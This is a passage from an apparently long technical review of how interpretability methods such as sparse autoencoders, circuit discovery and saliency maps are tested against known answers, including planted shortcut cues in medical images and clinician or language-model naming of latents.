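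These scores are high, but all 16 networks came from the same construction process as the training examples. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to such networks and note that there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real transformer. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks test only whether methods can locate a circuit, and builds on InterpBench to test whether they can also explain what its parts do.

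### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, moved closer to real use by testing methods mainly on four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1. The tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and completing a sentence with the right person's name. Since nobody knows the true circuits in these models, the benchmark's circuit track mostly scores faithfulness:

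faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

Here m measures how much higher the model scores the right answer than the answer to an altered prompt. The benchmark computes m(circuit) by replacing all activity outside the circuit with activity from the altered prompt, and m(empty) by replacing all activity in the model. If m is 4 for the full model, 0 for the empty circuit and 3 for a circuit with 1% of the connections, that circuit's faithfulness is 0.75.

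The benchmark repeats this for circuits of many sizes and summarizes the results with two metrics. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so zero is best. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.5 has left out parts of the full model that suppress the answer, which improves the CPR but worsens the CMD. CMD is usually the better choice for auditing a clinical model, since a hospital wants to know about those parts too.

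Random circuits had a CMD of about 0.7, while the best methods scored below 0.1 on most tasks. Mueller and colleagues also included one network with a known circuit for the name task, on which the best method had an AUC of 0.81, against 0.44 for random scores. Activation patching applied to each connection in turn measures effects exactly, while the faster methods estimate them. It had the best CMD of any method on the name task in GPT-2, at 0.02, but surprisingly its AUC was only 0.28 on the known circuit. The team suggests that using fewer examples and testing connections one at a time hurt its performance. The results don't contradict each other, since they come from different networks, but they show that a method with a good CMD hasn't necessarily found the right connections.

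*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. Combining several methods helped, as did discarding connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. No entry won overall, and the results don't include scores on the known circuit for any of the new entries. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that a method called RelP had the best CMD on three Llama 3.1 tasks and the second best on the other two.

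The second track tests whether a method can find a particular variable inside a model. In one task, the variable is whether to carry a one when adding. The model must carry to compute 17 + 25, but not 30 + 47. If the method has found the carry signal, copying that signal from the model's run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32. Mueller and colleagues count how often such predictions are correct.

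SAE latents did no better here than the model's raw neurons. When the variable was the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, Llama 3.1 behaved as predicted 58% of the time with SAE latents, 66% with neurons and 77% with distributed alignment search, which learns directions specifically for that variable (all averaged over layers). For the carry signal, every method did poorly on Gemma 2, but the team says the model may have no such variable, so a low score could mean either that the method is bad or that the guess about the model is wrong.

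High scores can also mislead. In the 2025 competition, methods that allowed nonlinear relationships scored higher than distributed alignment search, but Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods might find variables that aren't in the model.

### Does faithfulness pick the right circuit?

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the better of two circuits gets the higher faithfulness score, using ten InterpBench networks and four tasks in ordinary language models. They made same-size alternatives to each reference circuit by swapping some of its components for others. They compared each circuit's faithfulness with how often it gave the same answers as the full model on new prompts.

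When activity outside the circuit was replaced with activity from other prompts, the worse of two altered circuits got the better faithfulness score in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the InterpBench task. Replacing it with zeros was much less reliable. In one task, the worse circuit then got the better score in 72% of comparisons involving the known circuit, and it matched the full model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average.

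Geng and colleagues argue that replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the parts that remain, so a circuit can score well because it copes with those unusual inputs. As evidence, they restored some of the original signals, which reversed 96 of the 100 wrong choices they had selected for the test. Their standard for the "better" circuit is itself behavioral, measured with activity from other prompts, so it doesn't directly check the mechanism. Still, the known circuits matched the full models at least 97% of the time, which suggests that the standard is sensible.

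### Do these results carry over to clinical models?

Clinical models differ from these systems in many ways, and the tests described here cover only some of them.

| Feature of clinical models | Covered by these tests? |
|---|---|
| Some findings are far rarer than others | Yes, for SAEs |
| Findings are correlated, and some are subtypes of others | Yes, in SynthSAEBench |
| The model may represent more properties than the SAE has latents | Yes, in SynthSAEBench |
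| The number of patients is limited | No |
| Properties such as heart size vary continuously and may not lie along one direction | No, the artificial features are all single directions |
| Inputs are images or heart tracings | No, the circuit tests use text and other sequences of symbols |
| The network found its own solution during training | Only where nobody knows the true circuit |
| Matched pairs of inputs are hard to make | No, the benchmarks supply them |

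The limited number of patients could matter a great deal. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each SAE on 200 million samples, so even the rarest feature, present in 1 of every 2,000 samples, appeared about 100,000 times. An equally rare finding would appear about 420 times in 840,000 X-rays.

The lack of matched pairs limits circuit methods in practice. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), circuit discovery has largely been confined to a standard set of tasks because well-formed pairs are hard to construct. This is a problem even for text datasets, where changing one word is often enough.

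The artificial data may be too hard in one respect. By Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's formula, each of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions has its nearest neighbor at a cosine of about 0.35. RayDINO's 1,024 dimensions could hold a million random directions with nearest neighbors at only about 0.15. A clinical model's features may therefore overlap less than those in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, and an SAE might recover more than 7–9% of them. The other differences might also make it recover fewer, so the experiment can't establish the recovery rate for a hospital's model.

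The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee correct latents. This holds even if the results don't transfer to other models, because a single counterexample refutes a general claim, and the experiment provides several in a setting where the correct latents were known. An explained variance of 0.71 is therefore not proof that an SAE has found a chest X-ray model's real features.

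## What can a signal planted in medical data prove?

Researchers can get a known answer without artificial activations by adding a cue to some real medical images so that it predicts the diagnosis, then training a model on the images in the ordinary way. If the model learns to use the cue, the researchers know one fact about its mechanism and can check whether an interpretability method finds it.

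The researchers know that the model relies on the planted cue, but they don't know which components detect it or how the network combines it with the rest of the image, because training determined those details. A planted signal can therefore test claims that a model contains a piece of information and uses it, but it can't confirm a detailed circuit.

### Running the test

The cues themselves are easy to make. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, added them to 2,914 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection, and to 1,120 skin images from a similar collection called ISIC. One cue was faint random noise over the whole image, with values between 0 and 0.15 at each pixel, which imitates the traces that scanners leave. Another was a small square, in either a fixed or a random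 place, which stands in for hospital tags and medical devices. The team was testing a way to prevent shortcuts, but the same cues would serve to test an interpretability method:

1. Insert the cue into the training images so that it predicts the label, for example in 95% of X-rays with a pneumothorax and 5% of those without.
2. Train one model on these images and another on the untouched originals.
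3. Add the cue to some test images and remove it from others, to confirm that the first model's answers depend on it.
4. Give the first model to people who don't know what the cue is, or whether there is one, and have them apply the method.
5. Compare their findings with the cue.
6. Repeat the test with a cue that is equally common in both classes, which gives the model no reason to use it. If the method reports that the model relies on this cue, that is a false alarm.

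The third step is necessary because a model may not rely strongly on a cue that correlates with the label in its training data. Boland and colleagues compared the proportion of positive cases a classifier caught when the cue pointed to the right answer with the proportion it caught when the cue pointed to the wrong one. With a fixed square that predicted pneumothorax perfectly, the difference was 1.00, so the classifier caught every case with the square and none without it. When they lowered the cue's prevalence to 75%, the difference fell to 0.39, and for a square in a random place it was 0.20.

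A test for shortcut learning also needs a comparison model trained on untouched images, because adding noise can change a classifier's answer even if the classifier never learned noise as a shortcut. On skin images, a classifier that had never seen the noise in training had a difference of 0.41, compared with 0.25 for one trained with the noise at 75% prevalence. The likely reason is that noise destroys texture that the classifier needs.

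For an SAE, the fifth step needs a rule for what counts as finding the cue. A reasonable rule requires a latent that is active on images with the cue, inactive on the same images without it, and recognizable as the cue by someone who hasn't been told what was planted. If the cue accompanied every pneumothorax in training, the SAE might learn a single latent for both, which should count as partial recovery at best. The result also depends on whether the SAE's own training data contained the cue, because otherwise nothing in training would favor a latent for it.

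Planting a cue is useful for circuit methods because it produces two copies of the same X-ray that differ only in the cue, which can serve as a pair of inputs for activation patching.

### What planted cues revealed about saliency maps

Much of the experience with this design comes from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected a prediction. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. The cues were a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. The team measured reliance by taking images that the model did not already assign to the cue's class and adding the cue:

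reliance = (images that move into the cue's class) / (all images tested)

A model counted as relying on the cue if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

The team then scored how closely each saliency map matched an ideal map that highlighted only the cue, with 1 meaning identical. For models that estimated bone age from hand X-rays and relied on the tag, four saliency methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81. Maps from normal models shown the same tagged X-rays scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so the methods were highlighting the tag partly because it was conspicuous. On the dog photographs, one method's maps scored higher for the normal model (0.76) than for the model that relied on the tag (0.71). No method reliably revealed reliance on the blur.

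Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). When the classifier relied on a planted cue, people who hadn't been warned about such cues gave a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. Among people who had been warned, only TCAV, which tests a model's sensitivity to a concept the user specifies, lowered the median to 2. The explanations made people more hesitant, but mostly didn't lead them to reject a defective model.

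In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) ran the test on CheXpert X-rays. They trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart and planted one of three cues (a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction) in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive images. The test images contained the cue at the same rate, so good accuracy couldn't reveal whether a classifier relied on it. When every positive image contained the cue, the AUC was almost 1.

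They scored each method by the share of the cue's pixels that fell in the top 10% of its map, using only images where the cue changed the prediction. The best results came from SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, and Attri-Net, a classifier designed to be interpretable. SHAP was very good at finding tags but did poorly on the bright lines. It scores an image in blocks, and a block can easily cover a small tag.

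Guided backpropagation, an older saliency method, scored about the same whether or not the model relied on the cue. In Adebayo and colleagues' bone-age test, it had highlighted a known tag best but also produced the strongest false alarms. One would expect both results from a method that picks out prominent shapes regardless of how the model uses them. But *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a different way to compare methods and argued that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all.

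### False alarms from a cue the model never saw

More recent work has moved from pixels to internal activations. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) made versions of a skin image set in which between 0% and 90% of the melanomas contained the planted outline of a microscope lens, and trained a classifier on each version. Their method, ICON, estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each listed concept explains, after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis. They compared it with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a concept from the activations.

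The most revealing test used the classifier trained on images without the microscope, so the microscope's correct importance was zero. ICON estimated it at less than 1% in the last two layers. The probe's estimate rose as high as 12% as the team paired microscopes with melanoma more often in the audit images, because it reflected a correlation in those images rather than the model's use of the microscope.

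SAE studies that name latents by correlating them with diagnostic labels could make the same mistake. If an audit set contains many collapsed lungs with drains, a latent that detects drains will correlate with the label for collapsed lung.

The early layers of the clean classifier also encoded the microscope, but its last few layers filtered it out. An SAE trained on an early layer could therefore have a latent that tracks the microscope very accurately, even though the classifier did not use the microscope in its predictions.

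### Has anyone tested SAEs or circuits this way in medicine?

Four arXiv searches for medical imaging papers from 2025 onwards found no study that planted a cue in medical data and then checked whether an SAE or circuit method recovered it. Such studies may still exist, because the searches did not cover PubMed or work on ECGs and health records.

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) planted static noise in electrocardiograms and found a group of neurons in the classifier that clearly focused on the noise. These were the network's own neurons, not SAE latents. The paper also grouped the recordings by how the classifier had processed them, and one group contained 50% of the test data, exactly the share with planted noise.

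The closest circuit-style study, *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026), used text already on the images. It examined attention heads, which move information between parts of an image. In 62% of 200 chest X-rays, one head focused on the top-left corner, where hospitals often print labels. Painting over that corner with realistic texture raised the head's attention to the lungs by a factor of 1.52 in those X-rays and hardly changed it in the rest.

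Muhumuza and Kalenzi then removed the head from a chest X-ray classifier, which changed 4.9% of predictions on the X-rays where the head had focused on the corner and 5.2% on the others. Removing three heads changed more predictions, but again no more often on the X-rays with the corner focus than on the others. They conclude that other components carry the same information.

The results would look similar if the classifier didn't use the text. The painting test measured attention rather than diagnosis, and the head already behaved this way in a model trained on general photographs. A planted label could distinguish these two explanations. If adding the label changed the diagnosis but removing the heads made no difference, other components would have to be responsible for the change.

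### A chest drain as the known answer

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has run most of the steps using a real cue already present in the images, the chest drain. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) selected 1,152 CheXpert X-rays, half with both a pneumothorax and a chest drain and half with neither, so that the drain perfectly predicted pneumothorax in this set. They then trained a simple classifier to detect pneumothorax from the 768-number output of RAD-DINO, a frozen foundation model.

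The team trained an SAE with 12,288 latents on RAD-DINO and kept the 120 that best separated X-rays with and without pneumothorax. For each latent, they gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 five X-rays with the active regions highlighted, but no drain labels, and had it score whether the latent marked a misleading cue.

The test was only partly blind. One version of the instructions stated that every pneumothorax case in the training data had a drain, and the team kept the 24 latents Claude rated most clearly as tubes. The other version didn't mention drains but listed medical devices among the things to look for. It led to 38 latents, 18 of which were also in the first set. The other 20 included latents for ECG leads, printed text and image borders. Nobody knows whether the classifier used those cues, so these latents can't be counted as hits or false alarms.

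To find directions it could remove, the team scored 600 X-rays with the selected latents and paired high scorers with low scorers that had the same diagnosis. The average difference within pairs gave one direction, and the main ways the differences varied gave seven more. A drain direction computed from the drain labels had an overlap of 0.98 with this eight-dimensional subspace, where 1 would mean that it lay entirely inside.

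A random eight-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space would have an overlap of about √(8/768) = 0.10, so the result is far from chance, but it does not mean that a single latent matched the drain. A stricter comparison would put randomly chosen latents through the same procedure, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

The team also used drain labels to balance the 600 X-rays and to choose its settings, which it based on accuracy for patients grouped by diagnosis and drain. A hospital that didn't know what the shortcut was couldn't do either.

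Those labels came from an automatic detector and will contain some errors. Kina and Petersen faced the same problem in their CheXpert experiment. Their drain detector, trained on annotations from Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images, so they kept only its most confident predictions. Planting a cue avoids this problem because researchers know exactly which images contain it.

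### Does a successful repair show that the method found the right cue?

Fel and colleagues retrained the classifier with a penalty for relying on the subspace. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain (each present or absent). The original classifier scored 33.3%, and one trained on balanced data scored 56.0%. Several of the retrained classifiers did at least as well as the one trained on balanced data.

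Each group had only 25 test patients, so the standard error of an accuracy p, √(p(1 − p)/25), is nearly 10 percentage points here. Rough 95% intervals are 18–53% for the original classifier and 37–73% for the balanced one. A repaired classifier could easily beat the balanced one by a few points just because of which patients were in the test set. Averaging the results over three training runs doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because the number of patients stays the same.

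Taking the lowest of four group scores also pulls the result down. With groups this small, a classifier with a true accuracy of 65% in every group would have an average worst-group score of about 55%. Coin flips would average about 40%, so replacing the shortcut with random guesses would be enough to improve on 33.3%. The increase to 56% is larger than that, but the experiment is too small to show how much of it would hold up with more data.

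Even a large and certain improvement wouldn't show that the method had identified the right cue. The two sets of latents had different contents but led to similar repairs, so we couldn't tell from the repairs which set described the shortcut better. Kina and Petersen greatly improved their classifier by adjusting its final scores, without identifying anything inside it.

A repair can also be weak even when the method identified the signal correctly. *S²COPE* (2026) studied skin images in which colored stickers tend to appear beside benign lesions. Its method produced concepts such as "orange circular marker" without being given any information about stickers. Before the repair, inserting a sticker caused errors on 74.9% of the malignant lesions that the classifier had got right. After the team filtered the training data and retrained the classifier, the figure was still 59.9%.

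A repair would be better evidence if it came with controls. Applying the same penalty to a random subspace, or to latents that Claude had judged to be real signs of pneumothorax, should not produce the improvement.

### Scanners and hospitals as recorded cues

Pathology archives often record where and how a laboratory prepared and scanned each slide, so researchers have another known cue. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) used prostate cancer samples from a single archive, including 8,141 matched pairs of images from two scanners. They trained an SAE with 3,840 latents and a classifier that used the latents to tell the scanners apart. They then set the latents that most strongly indicated the second scanner to zero and used the rest to predict whether the cancer would return within five years.

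| Input to the relapse classifier | AUC on the two scanners used to train the SAE | AUC on four unfamiliar image sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 0.684 | 0.614 |
| All SAE latents | 0.693 | 0.609 |
| 256 scanner latents removed | 0.696 | 0.610 |
| 3,500 scanner latents removed | 0.692 | 0.622 |

The gains from removing latents are small. The largest, 0.013 on the unfamiliar images, required removing 91% of the dictionary, which is hard to describe as removing scanner information while keeping the biology. A classifier with only 340 inputs might do better on new data just because it is simpler. Removing 3,500 random latents would test this.

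The method also had no scanner shortcut to find, because Witte and colleagues trained the relapse classifier on images from one scanner, so the scanner could not have predicted relapse in the training data. Their experiment usefully tests whether a model works on images from unfamiliar equipment, but it doesn't test whether the method can recover a cue that the model relies on.

The "scanner" latents often responded to the same tissue in both scanners' images. This suggests that changing the scanner changes how strongly many tissue latents activate, rather than activating a separate scanner latent. If so, searching for a single scanner latent would miss the cue even if the SAE had captured its effects.

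Hospital identity can be just as spread out. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) used pathology images in which the hospital predicted the class, mainly through a color cast. A method that clusters saliency maps grouped the images by an obvious black bar in a few of one hospital's images instead of by the color cast.

### What would 18 out of 20 mean?

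Suppose a team plants 20 different cues, each in its own model, and an SAE-based audit finds 18. The recovery rate is 90%, but 20 cues is a small sample. One standard formula for a 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.9, n = 20 and z = 1.96, it runs from about 70% to 97%.

The interval accounts for luck in which cues the team happened to draw from some larger collection of similar cues. It covers natural shortcuts only if they resemble the planted ones. To see how much this matters, suppose 15 of the cues were tags and squares and the other five were spread across the image:

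| Planted cues | Found | Recovery rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 18 | 90% | 70–97% |
| 15 tags and squares | 15 | 100% | 80–100% |
| 5 spread across the image | 3 | 60% | 23–88% |

A hospital worried about differences between scanners should look at the last row, which is almost uninformative.

The false alarm rate measured on the controls needs a confidence interval too. If the audit raised no false alarms on 20 cues that the models didn't use, the true rate could still be as high as 16%. Suppose the hospital then checks 100 possible cues, five of which are real shortcuts. With a 90% recovery rate and a 16% false alarm rate, the audit would find four or five of the real shortcuts and raise about 15 false alarms, so fewer than one warning in four would be correct.

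### Cues that are too easy, and diseases that are diffuse

Planted cues are often easier to find than natural ones. A square that marks every positive case in a balanced dataset appears in half the images, and SAEs tend to learn common, strong directions first. A natural shortcut might appear in 1% of images and predict the label only moderately well. Researchers can make the test more realistic by reducing the cue's size, contrast and frequency until the method fails, and can then report the levels at which it failed.

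Researchers can also choose cues that existing models react to. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) added four purple dots to artificial skin images, imitating the pen marks that dermatologists make, and measured how the model's estimate of malignancy changed. This test requires no retraining and shows whether a cue is worth including in a larger one.

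The result can also depend on which layer the SAE is trained on. Boland and colleagues attached small classifiers to successive layers and found that noise made the classifiers overconfident from the earliest layers, while squares did so mainly in later ones. An SAE trained on one layer might therefore do well on one kind of cue and badly on the other.

Models can detect cues that people cannot see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites earlier work in which models predicted patients' race from several kinds of medical image, though experts could see no sign of it. A latent for such a cue might exist, but nobody could name it from the images that activate it most.

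Many signs of disease are also spread out or gradual, such as the haze of fluid in the lungs, an enlarged heart or a shrinking brain. Good results with squares and tags are little evidence that an SAE would find these. SimBA, a set of artificial brain scans that Boland and colleagues also used, is a closer match because both the sign of disease and the shortcut are changes in brain shape. Telling the two apart is a much harder test than finding a square. But somebody also designed the disease in those scans, and a real disease may change the brain in ways that nobody thought to simulate.

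## Does agreement with clinicians' annotations show that a latent is real?

Planted cues have known answers but don't look like most diseases. For real diseases, the closest thing to a known answer is what clinicians have written about the images or drawn on them. Researchers compare latents with this record by correlating them with diagnostic labels, asking clinicians to judge the latents or their names, or having a language model name the latents and then score the names.

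### Correlating latents with diagnostic labels

Renzulli and colleagues trained MedSAE on the embeddings of MedCLIP, a model that matches chest X-rays with text. They then took 200 CheXpert X-rays for each of 14 labels, or 2,800 in all, and computed the correlation ρᵢⱼ between every latent i and every label j. To see whether a latent's correlations were concentrated on one label, they turned them into shares and computed the entropy:

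pᵢⱼ = |ρᵢⱼ| / (|ρᵢ₁| + … + |ρᵢ₁₄|)

Hᵢ = −(pᵢ₁ log₂ pᵢ₁ + … + pᵢ₁₄ log₂ pᵢ₁₄)

The entropy of a latent's correlations with the 14 labels is 0 if it correlates with only one label and 3.8 if it correlates equally with all of them. MedSAE's latents averaged 2.25, and MedCLIP's raw units averaged 2.38. These averages are equivalent to correlating equally with 4.8 and 5.2 labels, so the improvement is small. The team also picked the SAE settings that gave the lowest entropy on these same X-rays, an advantage the raw units didn't have.

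Software extracted most of the labels from radiologists' reports, so they are not clinicians' direct judgments. Radiologists labelled fewer than a thousand of CheXpert's more than 200,000 X-rays for the dataset and software labelled the rest, so a set of 2,800 must consist mainly of the software's labels.

Labelling errors limit how closely even a perfect latent can agree with the labels. Suppose 5% of patients have a finding, and the labelling software detects 90% of those cases but also labels 5% of the other patients as having it. A latent that was active for exactly the patients with the finding would have a correlation of only 0.64 with the labels. A latent that also tracked the software's mistakes would have a higher correlation.

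### Choosing the best of 6,144 latents

A large dictionary will contain some latents that match a label by luck. Suppose an SAE has 6,144 latents, eight for each number in a 768-number embedding, and a team searches them for one that tracks pneumothorax in 500 patients. Suppose also that none of them has anything to do with pneumothorax. Each latent's correlation with the label would then vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√500, or 0.045. But the team reports the largest of the 6,144 correlations. For m independent latents and n patients, this is roughly

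largest chance correlation ≈ √(2 ln m / n) = √(2 × 8.72 / 500) ≈ 0.19

The formula slightly overestimates at this size, and the expected value is closer to 0.175. A latent the team had chosen in advance would need a correlation of only 0.09 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. About 300 of the 6,144 latents would pass that threshold by chance.

Searching for a match with any of 14 labels raises the figure from 0.19 to 0.21. Real latents aren't independent, which lowers the figure, but only slightly, because it depends on the number of latents, m, only through its logarithm. With 1,000 independent latents, it would still be 0.17.

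Researchers can guard against chance matches by choosing the latent on one set of patients and measuring its correlation with the annotations on another. The second set had no part in the choice, so a latent that matched the first set only by chance should do no better on the second than any other unrelated latent.

| | Correlation in the 250 patients used to choose | Correlation in 250 new patients |
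|---|---|---|
| Best of 6,144 unrelated latents | About 0.26 | Usually between −0.12 and 0.12 |
| A latent whose true correlation is 0.4 | About 0.4 | Usually between 0.29 and 0.50 |

The data have to be split by patient, because images of the same person are not independent evidence. Wesp and colleagues had 909,873 images, but these were slices of only 1,844 CT and MRI scans, about 490 per scan, and neighboring slices look almost the same. They withheld every scan from three institutions for testing, which also helps detect latents that work in only one hospital.

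Splitting the data doesn't help with confounding, because a latent for chest drains could match the pneumothorax label in both halves. To tell whether a latent tracks the drain or the pneumothorax, researchers need patients who have one without the other.

### Asking clinicians

In *Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026), clinicians tested the names given to latents in an SAE from a system that retrieves medical texts in answer to questions. The five medical experts read a latent's name and a passage, then predicted whether the latent would be active. They were right about 27 of 30 passages (95% interval about 74–97%), and all three errors were active latents that they had predicted would be inactive.

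The latents in this test came from the 60 with the best automatic scores, so the result applies to the best names, not typical ones. In another of the paper's examples, a question about how kidney stones affect quality of life activated a latent called "pandemic impact". That name is too narrow, because the latent probably responds to the impact of health problems more generally.

In *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024) asked a radiologist to judge generated X-ray reports, which are further removed from the latents. Their system, SAE-Rad, has 49,152 latents trained on the chest X-ray model RAD-DINO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named each latent from the radiologists' reports for the ten X-rays that activated it most, without seeing the images. For a new X-ray, Claude then combined the names of the active latents into a report.

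One radiologist, in the third year of specialty training, reviewed reports on ten X-rays without knowing which system had produced them. The systems included SAE-Rad, CheXagent (a model trained to write such reports), and a baseline that copied the report of the most similar X-ray in the training data.

| | SAE-Rad | CheXagent | Copied report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 59 | 62 | 44 |
| Sentences edited or deleted | 45 (76%) | 52 (84%) | 35 (80%) |
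| Edits to errors of significant clinical impact | 3 | 8 | 5 |

SAE-Rad made the fewest serious errors, but a difference of a few sentences across ten X-rays could easily be luck, and another radiologist might have edited differently. Also, the study evaluated reports rather than latents. A sentence about an enlarged heart can be correct even if the latent behind it responds to something that merely accompanies an enlarged heart.

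The paper's sample of Claude's reasoning shows how this could happen. Claude counted an enlarged heart in seven of ten reports and an abnormal aorta in five, and named the latent for both. Its instructions were to join elements with "and" and avoid "or". The latent might respond only to the enlarged heart, or to some other sign of age that tends to occur with both.

Pathologists had a much larger role in Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*. Gleason grading classifies prostate cancer by the architecture of its glands, from pattern 3, with well-formed glands, to pattern 5, where cells form cords or solid groups. The team trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on 4,048 biopsy slides, then trained it further on 812 small tissue cores where three pathologists had each outlined structures such as cribriform (sieve-like)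 glands. This second stage taught the SAE to predict what fraction of the pathologists had marked each spot, using as few latents as possible. The 69 latents it relied on to predict six of these structures were named after them.

Agreement with the pathologists is therefore partly a product of the training, so the informative tests use new pathologists or new tissue. On cores annotated by panels of pathologists left out of the training, the AUC was between 0.90 and 0.95 for four structures, but 0.76 for poorly formed glands and 0.72 for comedonecrosis, a form of dead tissue. On biopsies from another hospital, the cribriform latents had an AUC of 0.85, but with only 21 patients, the 95% interval was 0.72 to 0.98. An ordinary network trained on the same outlines scored 0.82, which is not distinguishably worse.

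The names also fit groups of latents better than individual ones. All 16 latents named for well-formed glands responded most to those glands, but only 3 of the 12 named for solid groups and 1 of the 5 named for comedonecrosis responded most to the structure they were named for. Most of these latents also belonged to the set for cords, which the pathologists often drew in the same places. The 12 solid-group latents added together still had an AUC of 0.94, so a good score for a group doesn't show that each latent in it is named correctly.

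### Letting a language model name the latents

Few clinicians have time to examine thousands of latents, so most teams use language models. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* gives the fullest account of how often this works, because it scored almost all 16,384 latents in an SAE trained on MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts chest X-ray reports. GPT-4o named each latent from 50 text examples, and a language model then used the name to predict whether the latent would be active on up to 200 other examples.

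Only 288 latents (1.8%) had an F1 above 0.75, while 46% scored below 0.5, the score expected from random guessing. Even 0.75 isn't far above the 0.67 that a judge would get on a balanced test by answering "active" every time. Some latents scored very well, including one for the placement or removal of chest tubes, at 0.96.

Renzulli and colleagues used MedGemma to name each latent from 15 X-rays that activated it strongly and 15 that activated it moderately. MedGemma then sorted 30 active and 30 inactive X-rays by whether the name applied. The team found 21 distinct names with an accuracy of at least 70%, compared with two for MedCLIP's raw units.

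This comparison is less favorable to MedSAE than it looks, because MedSAE had 8,192 latents and MedCLIP had only 512 units. The share that succeeded was 0.26% for MedSAE and 0.39% for MedCLIP. MedSAE's true share is somewhat higher, because the team left duplicate names out of the count of 21, and the team's plot of all the scores does favor the SAE.

Some names could also score well by luck. A judge tossing a coin would have a 0.0013 probability of getting at least 42 of 60 X-rays (70%) right. About 30% of the latents never activated, and among the other 5,700 or so, about eight would reach 70% by luck. The best name scored 82%, which luck would almost never produce. MedGemma also did worse when the team shuffled the names among the latents, so the names as a whole carried some information.

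Wesp and colleagues gave MedGemma a different task. For each of two image models, they selected the 100 latents whose most activating images had the most consistent sets of organs. MedGemma named each latent from five images and metadata such as scan type and body part. In a separate call, it saw the same images and ranked five names, one of them correct. Guessing would put the correct name first for about 20 of the 100 latents. MedGemma did so for 70 latents from BiomedParse, a biomedical model, and 83 from DINOv3, a general-purpose one.

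That is far better than chance, but the test was easy. The wrong names came from randomly chosen latents, so they could describe a different body part or type of scan. The judge also saw the same images that were used to write the name, so a name could pass without fitting other images. The dataset excluded diseased patients, so the test did not assess names for diseases.

In all, clinicians judged the names of latents directly in only one of these studies:

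| Study | Labels or texts behind the names | Who or what named the latents | Who or what checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renzulli and colleagues | X-rays, with labels mostly from software | MedGemma | MedGemma |
| Wesp and colleagues | Scans and their metadata | MedGemma | MedGemma |
| *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* | Text from reports and prompts | GPT-4o | A language model |
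| Abdulaal and colleagues | Radiologists' reports | Claude | One trainee radiologist, judging whole reports |
| Bouchacourt and Brison | Medical questions and articles | Software, including a language model | Five medical experts |
| Zafeiriou and colleagues | Pathologists' outlines | Training on the outlines | Outlines by other pathologists |

### A well-named latent can miss most cases

Looking at the images that activate a latent reveals its precision but not its recall, which doctors call sensitivity.

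Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays show a pneumothorax (collapsed lung), and a latent is active on 20 X-rays, 19 of which show one. Its precision is 95%, and the ten images that activate it most strongly might all show a pneumothorax. But its sensitivity is only 19%, because it is inactive on 81 of the 100 cases.

A test like MedSAE's would barely reflect the 81 missed cases. A perfect judge given the name "pneumothorax" would get 28 or 29 of 30 active X-rays right. The missed cases are among the 980 inactive X-rays, so a random sample of 30 of those would contain only two or three. The judge would therefore get about 56 of the 60 X-rays right, giving the name a score of 93%.

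In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured the sensitivity of latents in a general-purpose language model. They gave 15 texts that activated a latent to GPT-4.1-mini, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents with excellent interpretability scores, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

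Poor imitation of the real examples explains little of these failures. In a blinded check, human judges rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it.

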